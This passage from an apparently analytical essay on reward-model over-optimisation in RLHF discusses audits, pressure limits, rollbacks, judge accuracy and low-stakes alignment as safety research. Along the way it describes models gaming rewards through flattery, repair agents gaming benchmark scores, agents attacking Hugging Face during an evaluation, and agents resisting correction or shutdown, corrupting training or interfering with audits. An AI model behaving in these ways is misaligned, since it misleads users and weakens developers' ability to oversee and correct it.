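The developer can escape exponential growth only through generalisation, which the simplified world leaves out. If the reward model generalises, a policy trained on it writes better responses to new prompts, so the next round's draws come from a better distribution. The refitting experiments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that adaptive collection saves labels, but not how the number of labels needed grows over many rounds. A developer can find out by recording how many comparisons each round needs to restore the reward model to a fixed accuracy on the current policy's outputs. A roughly constant number means that corrections are generalising,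 while one that triples every round will soon exhaust the budget.

### An audit that training never touches

To stop when the true objective falls, developers need a measure of it that is kept out of the reward. Suppose experts compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's on 400 fresh prompts. The standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a true win rate of 55% would usually be distinguishable from 50%. These 400 judgements are only 0.4% of a budget of 100,000 comparisons.

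Neth points out that true utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimisation, and that the effects of optimisation may be delayed. An audit can deal with unrelated causes by comparing both policies on the same prompts at the same time. Delay is harder to deal with, because the harm from flattery, for example, may take months to appear. The audit's judges should also have different weaknesses from the judges who supply the training labels. Otherwise the audit may share the reward's errors, as OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o probably did.

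An audit also loses value if the developer uses it to choose between versions. If ten versions are equally good, the one with the best audit result will look, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, or nearly four points in this example. Choosing a version on one sample and auditing it on another avoids this bias. The audit prompts also need updating, because a widely used system changes what people ask of it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this feedback performativity.

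### A limit on each round and a clean restart point

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's speed limit corresponds to a cap on the optimisation pressure in each round. For a language model, nobody knows in advance how much pressure the proxy can take before it becomes unreliable. The angle-based stopping rule requires the angle between the proxy and the true objective, and the label budget requires p. A developer who knows neither value can increase the pressure in small steps and audit after each.

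The harm from overshooting the peak depends on how suddenly the true objective falls. On the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.00 after 4 nats and is still 0.94 after 6.25 nats, so overshooting by 2.25 nats loses only 6% of the gain. An exploit can spread much faster. In the flawed-response example, if the developer lowers the weight of the KL penalty from 1 in steps of 0.1, the exploit's share of outputs rises from 2% to 6%, then 21%, then 62%. An audit of 200 outputs would include about 13 exploits after the first step, so the developer could stop well before the exploit dominates.

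The developer then needs an earlier version to go back to. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot changes the world itself, so each revision starts from the state the last one left. Mistakes in training are easier to undo, because the developer can restore an earlier policy exactly. Restarting from the supervised policy was also the most robust choice in the four-round experiments.

Restarting from an earlier policy removes an exploit only if that policy predates the exploit and the new training data contain no outputs the exploit produced. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models probably reached later models partly through examples that earlier models had written, so restoring old parameters but reusing such examples could bring a habit back. Developers therefore need to record which model wrote each training example.

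### Judges that keep their edge

The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees the whole state of the world and knows exactly how good it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the limits of human judgement to future work. With real judges, refitting the proxy removes an exploit only if the judges prefer the honest response to the exploiting one more than half the time.

The judges' edge is the amount by which their probability of choosing correctly exceeds one half. They need about 1/edge² comparisons for their preference to differ from chance by two standard errors. That is 100 comparisons if they choose correctly 60% of the time, 400 at 55% and 10,000 at 51%. If the policy becomes more persuasive and halves the edge every round, the number of comparisons needed to remove an exploit quadruples every round, faster than the label budget grows. At 50%, no number of comparisons is enough,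 and below 50%, refitting the proxy to the judges' choices makes the exploit stronger.

Judges therefore need to improve at least fast enough to keep their edge, but they need not be perfect. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge still made mistakes, but the policy's exploitation of it stayed roughly level during training. A developer can measure the edge in each round by having the judges assess the current policy's responses to tasks with known answers. For tasks where nobody knows the answer, the developer has to infer the edge from easier ones.

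### Errors that are cheap and reversible

Refitting corrects errors only after they happen, so the early errors must be tolerable. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* makes this condition precise by defining a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain.

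Under this condition, a developer does not have to foresee every difficult input. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new data corrects it, and the total loss is small. Christiano sets the goal of keeping the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision is proportional to ρk/√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. This average shrinks as T grows.

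Ignoring the constant, this formula's limit on average loss falls below ρ only when T exceeds k², the square of the delay. That takes more than a million decisions with a delay of 1,000, and more than 100 trillion with a delay of 10 million. Actual losses may be far smaller than this limit, but the formula shows why quick detection and retraining are valuable. The delay includes the time it takes to notice a problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but it took months to trace the goblins.

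Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect measure of how much each decision is worth. He chose low stakes to isolate the problem of finding such a measure, so the argument does not show that refitting on flawed judgements will work. A lesser limitation is that his proof sketch covers only convex problems, where gradient descent has a known guarantee, and he gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. It looks premature to declare the low-stakes problem solved with existing techniques, as one comment under the post does, when judges still reward flattery and developers have only partly repaired known failures.

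The low-stakes condition fails, as Christiano acknowledges, if AI systems can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because there may be no later round in which to correct them. Training conditions are not necessarily safe either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. A developer who relies on errors being low-stakes has to keep them that way by restricting what an agent can reach and requiring approval for irreversible actions.

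Decisions that each have low stakes can still be unsafe together. Christiano imagines a world full of safeguards, where any big change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, he writes, the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. Retraining would not help, because the judges would have approved each piece.

### Could optimisation outpace the repairs?

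Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how refinement might fail. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure, such as persuading someone, and much less well for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person understand the issue. For a while, people notice when proxies go wrong and improve them. As systems become more complex, improving the proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning and itself requires trial and error guided by another measurable target, so the correction process has the same weakness as the system it corrects.

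Developers have begun to automate repairs, but Chen and colleagues' agents sometimes tried to game the benchmark scores that guided them. The best reply to Christiano is that the agents' top-ranked repairs still held up on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Picking the best of about 150 attempts also applies only about 4 nats of optimisation pressure, so a held-out audit can stay reliable for the repair process after the policy has learned to exploit the reward. This reply covers failures that people can recognise once they look, but it does not answer Christiano's concern about slow changes that nobody can evaluate.

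Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the obstacle is the amount of information needed. They consider objectives that reward outcomes rather than actions. They observe that an untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two cases.

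They derive a lower limit on how much information a fixed proxy must contain about the true reward to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × D

D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one for the safety threshold and one for the result of optimising an arbitrary reward. The quantity a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Since the designer cannot know which outcomes will be attainable, the proxy needs something like a list of about 1/a safe alternatives.

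Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimising an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

The result assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of similar outcomes that share a reward. They argue that a group may be about as hard to attain as a single outcome, so the requirement stays enormous. But the difficulty depends on how broad the group is. A group such as "the power grid stays on and nobody has tampered with its sensors" is easy to attain in most environments. If people can teach a reward model broad groups like this one, *a* is much larger and the requirement shrinks.

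A stronger reply is that the designer need not supply all the information in advance. In Marklund and colleagues' simplest example, a designer who gives feedback after learning which outcomes are attainable no longer needs the long list of alternatives, which removes the factor 1/a and cuts the requirement from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3. They agree that their theory covers only rewards fixed at the start, and that continual updating should do better. They suggest that the agent could receive feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. But feedback after a catastrophe comes too late, so the agent would have to submit risky plans for judgement before acting on them, and the judges would have to understand those plans.

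Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. In their proof, a KL penalty like the one in RLHF sets the optimisation pressure. The theorem does not guarantee a large improvement or give a way to find the right level of pressure.

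Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops early. The objective also differs from what the developer intends. Whether that difference eventually does harm depends largely on how the tail of the training objective compares with that of the true objective, which nobody can write down to check. Developers therefore cannot know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They add that capable agents may learn to resist correction, because an agent that avoids being switched off or modified can usually achieve more of its objective. Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

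Their claim that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default goes further than their mathematical results about tails, which, as they acknowledge, hold only for specific families of distributions. A developer does not need to know the turning point in advance if the decline is gradual and an audit can detect it, as on the best-of-n curve. Setting a safety margin also requires a measured estimate of where the danger begins. Audited rounds can provide that estimate for ordinary chatbot training, where a developer can discard a bad policy.

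The reply fails if the agent can interfere with the audit or do lasting damage before anyone reads the results. In that case, a fixed limit on optimisation pressure and on what the agent can reach is easier to justify than a search for the turning point. Maier and colleagues do not say how tight the limit should be.
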